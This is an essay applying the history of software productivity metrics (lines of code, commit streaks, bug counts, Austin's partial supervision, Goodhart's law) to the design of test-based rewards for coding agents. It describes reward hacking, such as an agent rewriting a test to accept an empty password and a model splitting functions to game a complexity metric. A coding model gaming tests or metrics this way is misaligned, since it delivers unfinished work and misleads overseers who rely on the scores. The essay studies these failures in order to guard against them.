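# Lessons from software productivity measurement for rewarding autonomous coding agents

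## What a coding agent is rewarded for, and when a measure is valid

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to finish a software task. Companies that build these agents train them and compare them with rivals using scores based on whether the tests pass, a maintainer accepts the change, or users keep it. Employers have judged human programmers by similar measures for decades, and researchers have recorded where those measures failed to track good work and how programmers gamed them. This research bears on the question of which scores remain informative once developers have trained an agent to raise them.

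### The path of a software change

In an example adapted from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a website lets people log in without entering a password. Someone reports the fault as an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests. An agent picks up the issue, searches the code for the login routine and edits it. The result is a patch, a record of the lines to add and remove.

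Some measures of a patch don't require running the code. A manager can count its lines, and a program can score how similar its text is to the patch a human wrote for the same issue. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes SWE-RL, an issue-fixing system trained on such a similarity score.

Tests determine whether a coding agent is rewarded. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix. In the example, one of them submits an empty password and checks that it is refused. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and should still pass afterward, so they catch damage to existing features. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real issues from Python projects, a solution passes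 only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

The agent, or the person running it, then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code base that a maintainer reviews and then merges or declines. The review produces an approval or a grade against a written list of criteria, and the merge decision is a separate yes-or-no score. A language model can stand in for the reviewer. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) describes a review-based benchmark called FrontierCode, which aims to measure whether a human reviewer would merge the code. Besides running tests, its graders score such things as the quality of the agent's own tests and whether the change keeps to the scope of the task. Failing a single blocking criterion sets the graders' score to zero.

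After that the software goes into use, and some faults surface only much later. Users keep the agent's edits or undo them, and these reactions can also serve as a score. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, converts interactions with its Composer model into reward, according to a daily.dev summary of the company's account.

Scores taken later on this path are closer to the project's goals, but they are harder to collect and depend on more factors. *Teaching Software Metrology* (Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the trade-off with an imaginary bug-finding tool. The bugs it finds are easy to count, but its value comes later, when developers fix those bugs, faults become rarer, the code improves and the project succeeds. User satisfaction also depends on design, choice of features and pricing, so it is weak evidence about any one patch. Test results come early and depend mostly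 on the patch, which helps explain why most training uses them as the score.

### How a score becomes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and an algorithm makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The reward is the score the model is trained to raise. Masud and colleagues found that rewards from running code dominate the research, and recommend them for issue fixing wherever a repository has tests. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe as follows.

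1. The model attempts the same issue several times. Chance enters into its output, so the attempts differ.
2. A program runs hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works, on each final patch. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
3. The training program compares each attempt with the others at the same issue. In the version that Xu and colleagues use by default, it subtracts the average reward of the other attempts. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
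4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the steps in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and the steps in attempts with a negative one less so. Then it moves on to other issues and repeats the cycle.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at an issue and two pass. A passing attempt scores 1 and the other seven average 1/7, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. A failing attempt scores 0 and the other seven average 2/7, so its advantage is about −0.29. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the issue. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on a training system for coding agents, treats this as a main concern in choosing tasks. According to the survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), training by comparing attempts within a group has become a dominant approach.

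When Xu and colleagues applied this recipe to an open model with 30 billion parameters, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues it solved at the first try rose from 26.0% to 34.6%. Commercial developers use reinforcement learning on a far larger scale. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits reinforcement learning, together with further pretraining, for the abilities of a coding model the company sells.

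The reward's main limitation is how little information it contains. One number covers the whole trajectory, the full record of an agent's steps on a task. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that such a number cannot separate a useful decision about where the fault lies from a later edit that breaks the patch. The formula also has no term for how an attempt passed. If one of the two successful attempts repaired the login routine and the other satisfied the tests without repairing it, both receive 0.86.

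Small changes to the score can also have large effects. All-or-nothing grading gives a nearly correct patch the same score as a hopeless one. To distinguish them, Xu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed, but performance collapsed early in training. They blame the equal weight this gives every test. Most tests in a typical repository are pass-to-pass tests, many are easy, and dozens may exercise the same function. Suppose an issue has 98 pass-to-pass tests and 2 fail-to-pass tests. An agent that changes nothing scores 0.98, while an agent that fixes the fault but breaks three old tests scores 0.97, so training will favour doing nothing. When Xu and colleagues grouped tests that gave identical results, gave more weight to the groups that fewer patches passed, and also credited progress partway through an attempt, first-try success reached 38.3%.

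### Training on a score and evaluating with it

An evaluation has most of the same parts. Anthropic's guide calls each attempt a trial and defines a grader as the logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance. A grader can be a program, a language model or a person. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they may reject valid work that takes an unexpected form. Language models can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need to be checked against human verdicts. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

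Training uses the score to change the model, while evaluation leaves the model unchanged and gives people a score for decisions such as which model to release or buy. The same test suite can do either job, but a score that is good enough for one may not be good enough for the other. An evaluator can tolerate a grader that wrongly accepts one patch in fifty, provided the errors affect all models equally. In training, however, the model can learn to produce more of the patches that the grader wrongly accepts.

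Evaluation also creates pressure to optimise for a score. Anthropic recommends difficult evaluations partly because they give teams "a hill to climb", and describes evaluations as a way to define metrics that researchers can optimise against. A developer who tries twenty versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best benchmark score has selected for that score without any reinforcement learning. This pressure is weaker than in training, because people make far fewer such choices than a training run makes updates.

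### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the attribute it is supposed to measure. In *Software Engineering Metrics*, Kaner and Bond (2004) argued that their field had neglected it. They gave the example of a teacher who grades students by how near they sit to the lectern. A student at the front and centre gets 100, one in the far rear corner gets 0, and everyone else gets a grade in proportion to distance. Anyone can apply this rule consistently, but the grade has no connection to the quality of the student's work. It still counts as measurement under a well-known definition, the assignment of numbers to objects according to a rule. Kaner and Bond therefore also required that the rule come from a model or theory of the attribute, and that the numbers serve to describe that attribute.

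They proposed ten questions for any metric, here in shortened form:

1. What is the measure for?
2. How much does it cover: one person's work on one piece of code, or a whole company's output over years?
3. Which attribute is it meant to capture?
4. What is the natural scale of that attribute?
5. How much does the attribute itself vary?
6. What exactly is the metric, and what instrument takes the reading?
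7. What is the natural scale of the metric?
8. How much do the instrument's readings vary?
9. How does the attribute relate to the number?
10. What side effects will using the instrument foreseeably have?

Kaner and Bond first ask what a measure is for, and they add that validation matters more as the stakes rise. A rough measure may be enough for friends who coach each other. By that standard, a training reward needs unusually careful validation because it shapes the agent's later behavior.

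Benchmark designers often don't specify which attribute they want to measure. Berndt and colleagues examined the coding benchmarks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cited for their leading models in October 2026. Of the eight benchmarks with enough documentation to analyse, only two came with an explicit statement of what they were meant to measure, and the researchers had to infer it for the other six. Seven of the eight report a pass rate.

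The ninth question is about construct validity itself. Kaner and Bond want a model that explains why the reading should rise if the attribute rises by 20%, and by how much. A correlation is only a weak substitute. If keen students tend to sit near the front, distance from the lectern would predict learning fairly well, but it would still be a bad grade. *Making Software Metrics Useful* (Tempero and Ralph, 2026) makes the point with cyclomatic complexity, a popular metric that counts the independent paths through a piece of code. The metric measures the number of paths perfectly well but captures at most one facet of how complex the code is. It is easy to find pairs of functions where the one with the higher count looks simpler.

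A pass rate directly measures how often an agent's patches satisfy certain tests. It is a proxy for skill at software engineering, which most readers care about but cannot measure directly. Berndt and colleagues accept that passing tests may be evidence of skill at implementation, but they see no reason to extend that conclusion to understanding requirements, designing a system, reviewing code or maintaining it.

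Tempero and Ralph propose a remedy borrowed from psychology, which is to combine several imperfect indicators that each capture a different facet. This works well for evaluation but is harder to apply in training, where the indicators must be reduced to a single number. Masud and colleagues warn that if this number is a weighted sum, a high score on a secondary proxy can make up for failed tests. They advise requiring a patch to pass the tests before any other score counts.

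### What happens when the score matters

The tenth question is how people will behave once they know about the measure. If the teacher announces the lectern rule, students will come early and compete for the front row. Grades will rise without anyone learning more, and any correlation between seat and diligence will disappear. Kaner and Bond, who applied their questions to software bug counts, expect more such problems the more weakly a measure is related to its attribute.

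Robert Austin's 1996 book on measuring performance in organisations provides two terms for the problems a measure can cause. Distortion is a shift of effort from the real goal to looking good on the measure. Dysfunction is distortion so severe that the person produces less value than they would have without measurement. For an agent, the natural comparison is the same model before it was trained on the score.

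Goodhart's law is the general form of the idea. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to "collapse once pressure is placed upon" them, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audits of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997).

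Machine learning researchers usually call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on the proxy without doing the intended work. Reward hacking is narrower than distortion. An agent that repairs the login routine with unreadable code, because no grader checks readability, has distorted its effort but done the job. It hacks the reward if it instead rewrites the test to accept an empty password. An agent can do this without intending to cheat, if one of its attempts happens on the shortcut and the grader passes it. If that is the only one of eight attempts to pass, the other seven average zero and its advantage is 1, the largest value the formula allows.

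## Robert Austin's model of partly measured work

Employers can usually measure only part of a job. Economists have explained why paying for that part can mean less of the whole job gets done. Robert Austin, a management researcher who later taught at Harvard Business School, extended the argument, using software development as his main case.

### Paying for one task out of several

Older economic theory treated a job as a single task. It held that pay for results made people work harder and that its main drawback was exposing them to bad luck. This theory could not easily explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, proposed that when a job contains several tasks, pay for results also affects how workers divide their attention among them.

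Their opening example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and argued that a fixed salary would do less harm. Some teachers also cheated. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating.

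In the formal version, a builder renovating a house divides effort between attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot measure, and finishing on time, which the homeowner can. The homeowner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for timeliness. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder will do some work without a bonus, and that the burden of working depends only on total effort, so more effort on one task makes effort on the other more burdensome. They also assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing.

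Without a bonus, the builder does as much work as they are willing to do without an incentive and doesn't mind how it is divided between timeliness and detail, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. Any bonus for timeliness rewards only the hours spent on timeliness, so the builder spends no time on detail and the job is worthless. Penalising timeliness also fails, because the builder then neglects it and works less overall. The best contract is therefore a fixed price. Measuring timeliness better would not change this result, because the problem is that detail isn't measured.

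The crux is whether the tasks compete. In a more general version, and leaving out measurement noise, the best reward for a unit of measured effort is

B<sub>m</sub> − B<sub>u</sub> × C<sub>mu</sub> / C<sub>uu</sub>

B<sub>m</sub> and B<sub>u</sub> are the values of a little more measured and unmeasured effort. C<sub>mu</sub> is how much harder it becomes to add unmeasured effort as measured effort increases, and C<sub>uu</sub> is how much harder it becomes as unmeasured effort itself increases. If the tasks compete, C<sub>mu</sub> is positive and the best reward shrinks, sometimes below zero. If work on one makes the other easier, C<sub>mu</sub> is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more than its own value justifies.

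Holmstrom and Milgrom find support for the theory in fast-food chains. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees own the long-term value of the restaurant, so they will look after it even with a strong incentive to sell. A salaried manager with a large sales bonus might let the restaurant run down. Other explanations are possible, but the difference is hard to explain with a theory that assumes workers have only one task.

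### No, full and partial supervision

Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, added a customer to the model of an employer and a worker. The customer needs a particular mix of efforts, and Austin judged every scheme by the value the customer receives. He also gave a larger role to internal motivation, the worker's own wish to do the job well. Holmstrom and Milgrom had assumed that workers were willing to do some work without incentives, but they did not ask how an employer might use that willingness to get more value.

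Austin calls a dimension of work critical if the job produces no value without it. His chapter *Three Ways of Supervising the Agent* distinguishes three regimes. Under no supervision, the employer measures nothing and pays a flat rate. Under full supervision, the employer measures and rewards every critical dimension. Under partial supervision, the employer measures and rewards only some of them.

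In a hypothetical case, a programmer divides effort between adding features, which the employer counts, and keeping the code easy to change, which nobody measures. The value to the customer is the two amounts of effort multiplied together, so neglecting either task leaves little value.

| Regime | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Full supervision | 5 | 5 | 25 |
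| Partial supervision | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Partial supervision gets more total effort from the programmer than no supervision (10 units against 8) but produces less value (9 against 16). This is dysfunction by definition, because the customer would have been better off if the employer had measured nothing. But measured effort rises from 4 to 9, so an employer who looks only at that column will rank partial supervision first and full supervision second.

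A weaker reward might have helped. Suppose the programmer can manage 10 units of effort. A small bonus for features could draw out the two spare units and give a mix of 6 measured and 4 unmeasured, worth 24. Under a stronger bonus, the programmer has no more spare effort, so each further unit of measured effort replaces an unmeasured one. A mix of 7 and 3 is worth 21, 8 and 2 is worth 16, and 9 and 1 is worth 9. Effort is already distorted at 7 and 3, but dysfunction begins only beyond 8 and 2.

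Whether partial supervision helps also depends on what the programmer would have done without measurement. If the programmer would have done 2 and 2, worth 4, the same mix of 9 and 1 would be an improvement. Partial supervision therefore does the most damage when people were already doing good work.

Adding measures for the missing parts of a job may not fix the problem. In a chapter of *Business performance measurement* (Neely, 2002), Austin and Pat Larkey retell Peter Blau's study of a government employment office that tried it. The office counted interviews with job seekers, so staff interviewed more, spent less time finding vacancies and placed fewer people in jobs. Managers then expanded the system to eight measures, including the share of interviews that led to a referral. Staff responded by destroying the records of interviews that had not led to one, and further measures did not solve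 the problem either.

Austin and Larkey give reasons to expect measurement to work even less well when the work depends on expertise. A manager may be unable to measure what matters. Defect counts, for example, are only weak evidence of whether software suits its user. Even with a good measurement, the manager may not be able to tell who caused the result or, if nobody has done the task before, whether the result is good. Austin concludes that software development is usually poorly suited to control by measurement. He offers two explanations for why employers keep trying. The innocent one is that they mistake partial supervision for full supervision. The "cynical" one is that designers of such systems sometimes carry on although they know the attempt is unlikely to work.

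Austin's alternative is delegation, in which the employer builds up workers' internal motivation and lets them decide how to divide their effort. He advises employers to compare the profit from the best available measurement scheme with that from the best use of delegation. In *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, a blogger objects that Austin offers no convincing way to get more output from people who already mean well. The reviewer also notes that delegation works only if workers know what the customer wants, knowledge that many companies leave to product managers.

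Some organisations measure heavily without the expected damage. Austin and Larkey describe Codman & Shurtleff, a division of Johnson & Johnson, where managers and staff discussed the numbers in long meetings and only the person responsible for a target could change it. Several psychologists had found that external rewards weaken internal motivation, and Austin and Larkey admit that it isn't entirely clear why this did not happen at Codman & Shurtleff. The case counts against the claim that measurement must fail, though the company's approach relied on a good deal of conversation and trust.

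### Measuring to motivate and measuring to learn

Austin divides measurement by its purpose. Motivational measurement is meant to change the behaviour of the people being measured, as a sales bonus does. Informational measurement is meant to inform managers without changing that behaviour. It may help them redesign a process or coordinate daily work, as when a print shop tracks its paper stock to avoid running out.

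Austin doubts that an organisation can keep measurement meant to inform decisions separate from measurement meant to motivate workers for long. A report that a software project is three weeks late can help a manager decide whether to add staff, how to plan the next project or whose pay to raise. Nothing in the report limits it to one of these uses, and the people who designed the measurement system usually can't control what later managers do with it. Workers know this, so unless they have unusual trust in their managers, they prepare for the possibility that any number will count in their evaluation. Even a number that never affects pay shows them what their superiors consider important.

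Advocates of measurement often compare a manager to a pilot reading cockpit instruments. In Austin's version, gremlins operate the wing flaps and the fuel flow. They also control what the instruments show, because they fear that the pilot will replace them, so the dials may look fine until the plane hits a mountain. He sees two ways to prevent this, both rare. Either the measures are so complete that nobody can subvert them, or the culture makes it unthinkable to use the numbers to judge people.

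Austin put 26 open-ended questions to eight recognised experts in software measurement, who disagreed about how measurement should be used. Most endorsed using it for experiments on work processes and for coordination, but some expected one system to motivate people and inform managers at the same time, which Austin thinks leads to dysfunction. Capers Jones compared measuring an organisation to a doctor checking pulse and blood pressure, and called some of the advice being given "measurement malpractice". Tom DeMarco had once considered dysfunction a rare anomaly, but after reading Austin's thesis, he and Timothy Lister wrote in the foreword to Austin's book that almost anything a manager measures will show some dysfunction.

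The interviews can't show how common each view was. According to the book's appendix on interview methods, five of the eight experts had ties to the Software Engineering Institute, a body that rated the proficiency of software organisations. The appendix also reports that four other experts declined to take part.

### When a higher proxy score means a lower true reward

Reinforcement learning has a mathematical counterpart to Austin's problem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which captures everything the designer wants, with a proxy reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. They call the two rewards hackable if there is any pair of policies, π and π′, such that

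J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and J<sub>true</sub>(π) > J<sub>true</sub>(π′)

where J is the average total reward a policy earns. The programmer's numbers meet this condition: a move from 4 and 4 to 9 and 1 raises the proxy from 4 to 9 and lowers the true value from 16 to 9.

A proxy can leave things out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, switching to a plan with a higher proxy score never leaves the owner worse off. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. In this example, leaving rooms out is safe only if their combined value is no more than that of any single room still rewarded.

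Such omissions are generally safe only under narrow conditions. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the learner can adopt any policy, including random mixtures of actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be useless because one of the two rewards is constant. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies. If the two directions differ, some small change in policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because small changes of this kind are still possible among them.

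When the learner must choose from a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this small condition to the original theorem. The result probably helps little with coding agents, because training adjusts a language model's probabilities by tiny amounts rather than picking from a short list.

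Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It depends on whether a harmful step exists, even though training may never take that step. It even counts cases where the proxy's only error is a low score for some wonderful behaviour, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. They conclude that designers must limit either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation, and should validate a trained policy before using it.

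Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this harm occurs in small artificial environments, such as grids with a goal in one corner, where they could calculate the true reward. They drew true rewards at random, built proxies that differed from them by varying amounts, and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy kept improving. Because that figure comes from random rewards in simple environments, it does not estimate the rate for coding agents, but the experiments show that the effect can occur without the learner trying to game the proxy.

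Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall with the same geometry. The possible policies form a many-sided solid in the space of action frequencies. Optimisation starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy reward, which also raises the true reward as long as the directions of the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. When it reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward. The programmer's effort follows the same kind of path. It grows from 4 and 4 units to 6 and 4, where it reaches the limit of 10, and then moves along that limit through 7 and 3 towards 9 and 1.

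This explanation suggests a remedy, which is to stop optimising early. If a designer can put an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues can calculate a point beyond which further optimisation might do harm. Stopping there prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule guards against the worst case. If the designer sets the limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds. To use this rule, developers of coding agents would have to know how far passing tests departs from good engineering, but Berndt and colleagues found that most benchmark designers have not stated what they intend to measure.

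A fall from the peak is a milder failure than Austin's dysfunction, in which value drops below its unmeasured level. At 7 and 3, the programmer produces less than the peak value of 24 but still well above the unmeasured value of 16. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition of reward hacking that is closer to Austin's standard. Under that definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as the same model before that training.

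### Which assumptions hold for a trained model

Austin's central assumption also applies to coding agents trained with test-based rewards. Such a reward does not measure readable code or sensible design unless a test happens to depend on them, so training is a form of partial supervision. Applying the other parts of his argument takes more care.

Dysfunction in Austin's sense requires a worker who would do some useful work without being measured. Coding models meet this condition, whether or not they have anything like motivation. The model that Xu and colleagues trained already solved about a quarter of its benchmark issues before they trained it. Its habits of writing clear code or checking its work come from earlier training, and they correspond to the programmer's unrewarded effort of 4 and 4. But these habits are less secure than a person's professional pride, because reinforcement learning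 directly alters the parameters that produce them. A worker may recover some enthusiasm after a bad bonus scheme ends, but a model stays as training left it until someone retrains it or restores a saved earlier version.

Flat pay does not work well as a remedy for coding agents. A programmer on a fixed salary still works and may still improve, but a model learns nothing when all its attempts earn the same reward. Developers who refuse to reward an incomplete measure avoid the distortion but lose the gain in ability.

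The comparison is weakest on effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder neglects detail because total effort is tiring. A model doesn't tire, but it has limits on steps, text and computing time. When those limits are tight, careful design competes with passing tests quickly, as it does for people. When they are loose, C<sub>mu</sub> in the formula is close to zero and the economic case for weakening the reward mostly disappears. Unmeasured quality can still decline, either because nothing in the reward maintains it or because a shortcut that passes the tests reduces it. A person who cheats spends time doing so, risks dismissal and usually feels some discomfort. A model is deterred mainly by the penalties that developers build into the reward and any reluctance instilled by earlier training.

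The problem is worse for models because they make more attempts. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 happens to find a way to pass without doing the work. A programmer who submits 200 changes a year has about a 2% chance of finding it that year. In a training run with a million attempts, this will happen about 100 times, and each successful use makes the next more likely. The comparison somewhat understates how often people find loopholes, since they also work them out deliberately and tell their colleagues.

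Developers have an advantage over the employers in Austin's model because they can record an agent's whole trajectory. Economists usually assume that an employer can't observe effort directly, but a developer can look up every file an agent opened and every command it ran, and can often tell which step caused a failure. Recording trajectories brings full supervision closer, but Austin and Larkey observe that a manager with the same information as a worker may still lack the expertise to evaluate it. Developers can't tell from a log whether a design will be easy to change in two years. Once they make a check of the log part of the reward, the agent's training also optimises against that check.

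Measurement may be easier to keep purely informational with models than with people. Employees change their behaviour if they even suspect that a measure will be used to judge them. During training, a score affects a model's parameters only if it enters the reward or the training data, so developers can compute a second score and leave it out of both. Keeping that score informational then depends on the developers' discipline, because using it to choose which version to release would make it a target.

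## Lines of code, commits and bug counts

The oldest measures of programming work count lines written, changes submitted and bugs found. They take almost no effort to collect because programmers' tools already record them. But they cover only part of the job, so an employer who rewards them is practising what Austin calls partial supervision.

### Lines of code

One common definition of a programmer's productivity is code size divided by programming time, such as lines of code per month. A program can count the lines in any project, which makes it easy to compare people and months. Writing more code also usually takes a human programmer more work.

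A count of lines of code needs validation, even though it can seem to be a direct measure. IEEE Standard 1061, an engineering standard for software quality metrics, presumes that a metric is valid if it is "direct", meaning that it doesn't depend on a measure of any other attribute. A well-known textbook gives lines of code as a direct measure of program length. Kaner and Bond reply that even length depends on what counts as a line and what counts as code. They also point out that defining a metric narrowly can make it look direct, even if nobody will use it to measure the attribute in the definition. Managers rarely care how long a program is, and use length only as a proxy for how much useful work someone did.

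Suppose two programmers each have a month to add the same feature. One writes 1,200 new lines. The other reuses existing functions to build it in 300 lines, then spends the rest of the month removing 500 lines of duplicated code. By net lines added, the first programmer scores 1,200 and the second −200, although the second leaves 1,400 fewer lines to maintain than the first. Rewarding short code instead would encourage programmers to cram statements together or leave out checks for bad input.

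Coding agents weaken the link between the length of code and the work behind it, because they can write an extra line with very little effort. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations, and a survey of 80 more. At one organisation, AI-written code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, which is 45 times the earlier rate. The interviewee who gave these figures could not say how much money the extra lines were worth.

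That is one person's account and the larger figure is a projection, but others described similar growth. One interviewee had written no code by hand for six months and had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Another recalled weeks when colleagues submitted a few hundred lines in total. They might now submit 10,000 or 20,000 in a week, and people had started to give up reading them. This interviewee had also found 1,000 lines duplicated elsewhere in a project, next to an unused function. Duplicates raise the author's line count, but colleagues have to review and maintain them. Lyu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that its agent Claude Code wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's code base as of May 2026. That figure shows how much the company relies on the agent but doesn't measure the code's value.

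Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, would be a worse way to rank programmers, because token counts measure resources used rather than work produced. An agent that spends an hour repeating failed attempts uses more tokens than one that finds the fault immediately.

### Complexity metrics and the size of the code

Complexity metrics seem better than measures of size because they describe how code is built, but their scores also tend to rise with size. Many apply to classes, units of code that combine data with the functions, or methods, that work on it. By the late 1990s, several studies had found that classes with high scores on these metrics had more faults. In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999) suspected that class size explained this finding, because a long class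 tends to have more methods and more connections to other classes, and also has more places for a fault to occur.

They examined 174 classes from a telecommunications system and recorded which ones contained a fault that had caused a failure in use. For each metric, they fitted one statistical model with the metric alone and another that added the number of lines. The table gives the factor by which the odds of a fault change when the metric rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between classes. A factor of 1 means no change.

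| What the metric counts | Metric alone | With size held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Methods in the class, weighted | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Other classes it is connected to | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Methods that a call to the class may run | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods it adds to those it inherits | 1.98 | 0.97 |

All four metrics predicted faults when used alone. With size held constant, none of them had an effect larger than chance could explain, but size still predicted faults in every model. El Emam and colleagues could also control for differences between programmers in 159 of the classes, and the pattern stayed the same.

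They considered the question open. Their data came from one system and did not distinguish trivial faults from serious ones. When they reanalysed another team's data on 32 classes, several design metrics still predicted faults after they controlled for size.

After a journal published a version of the study in 2001, Evanco (2003) argued in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"* that size is not a confounder. A confounder has to come causally before the variable whose effect it distorts, but designers can calculate many of these metrics before any code exists. If a class is long because of its design, holding length constant removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

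Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, tested how much class size accounts for the link between each of seven metrics and faults. Across 23 systems, size consistently had a significant effect on this link only for the number of connections to other classes. Results for the other metrics varied by system, so Tahir and colleagues advise people to check their own data. This weakens the general claim that complexity metrics add nothing to a line count, but it also means that nobody can assume they add something in a particular project. Tempero and Ralph would require anyone who proposes a new complexity metric to show that it correlates more strongly with other complexity metrics than with measures of size.

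A metric that predicts faults in ordinary code may stop doing so once someone rewards a low score. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor mention in passing, without figures, the example of a model that learns to split code into artificially small functions to game a complexity metric. To illustrate with cyclomatic complexity, a function with nine yes-or-no decisions scores 10. Splitting it into three functions with three decisions each lowers the highest score to 4. The program still makes the same nine decisions, but a reader now has to follow them through three functions. Splitting can make code clearer if each part does a recognisable job, but the score falls by the same amount if the parts are arbitrary.

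### Commits and GitHub's streak counter

A commit is a saved set of changes to a project. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, once showed each user's current and longest streaks on their profile. A streak was a run of consecutive days with at least one commit or similar contribution. GitHub did not pay users for streaks, although employers sometimes look at these profiles when hiring.

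On 19 May 2016, GitHub removed both counters without warning, so Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) treated the removal as a natural experiment in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*. They analysed 433,138 developers who had made at least 100 commits. They excluded automated accounts and anyone whose location they didn't know, because they needed locations to tell when each person's day ended.

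| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of streaks longer than 14 days | nearly 26 days | 22 days |
| Share of streaks of at least 14 days that passed 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Share of days with only one contribution, in streaks of 60 days or more | 36% | 32% |
| Share of contributions made at weekends, by developers with a streak of 20 days or more | 24.3% | 24.0% |

The first two rows compare streaks that began in early 2016 and early 2017, and the other two compare the year before the removal with the year after.

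Days with a single contribution are the best sign that people were contributing just to keep their streaks going. Someone with a long streak and nothing to add could extend it with one small commit. Before the streak counter was removed, single-contribution days were most common near the end of long streaks, where they made up more than 40% of days.

Among all developers, the share of work done on weekends fell by only 0.09 percentage points. To check that this was more than noise, Moldon and colleagues repeated their main weekend analysis as if the counters had disappeared in other weeks of 2016, and no earlier week showed as large a drop. Other things could have changed between one year and the next, but one of the largest falls in streaks over three years came immediately after the removal.

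Not everyone changed their behavior when the counters disappeared. People with streaks of more than 200 days carried on at first, and developers in China kept up their streaks at much the same rate. Many users who had joined a challenge to write code for 100 days in a row gave up, but others reached the goal and stopped almost exactly at day 100.

The study by Moldon and colleagues shows that a displayed number can change when and how people work even if no pay depends on it. It does not establish dysfunction, because they did not assess the software. A coding agent could exploit a reward for commits even more easily than a person could, since it can split one change into ten commits with almost no effort.

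### Bug counts as a measure of testers

Some companies base testers' bonuses or promotions on how many bugs each tester finds. Tom DeMarco, who co-wrote the foreword to Austin's book, wrote in 1995 that the defect count was the one metric worth collecting "now and forever". Kaner and Bond consider the count a poor measure of a tester, though they accept some other uses, such as a programmer counting their own bugs to learn what mistakes they tend to make.

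A good tester needs skill at finding bugs, but also diligence, the courage to report what managers would rather not hear, and a reputation that makes programmers take the reports seriously. Testers also plan tests, build tools, check documentation and coach colleagues, and some contribute entirely by helping others find bugs. Even a tester who works efficiently will have no bugs to report if the code contains none.

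Bug counts are hard to interpret. Suppose four testers find 1, 51, 950 and 1,000 bugs. If equal differences in the count meant equal differences in tester quality, the tester with 1,000 would be better than the one with 950 by as much as the tester with 51 is better than the one with 1. Kaner and Bond conclude that if this isn't true, and twice as many bugs doesn't mean a tester is twice as good, the count can at most rank testers. Even the ranking may be wrong if the testers worked on different code.

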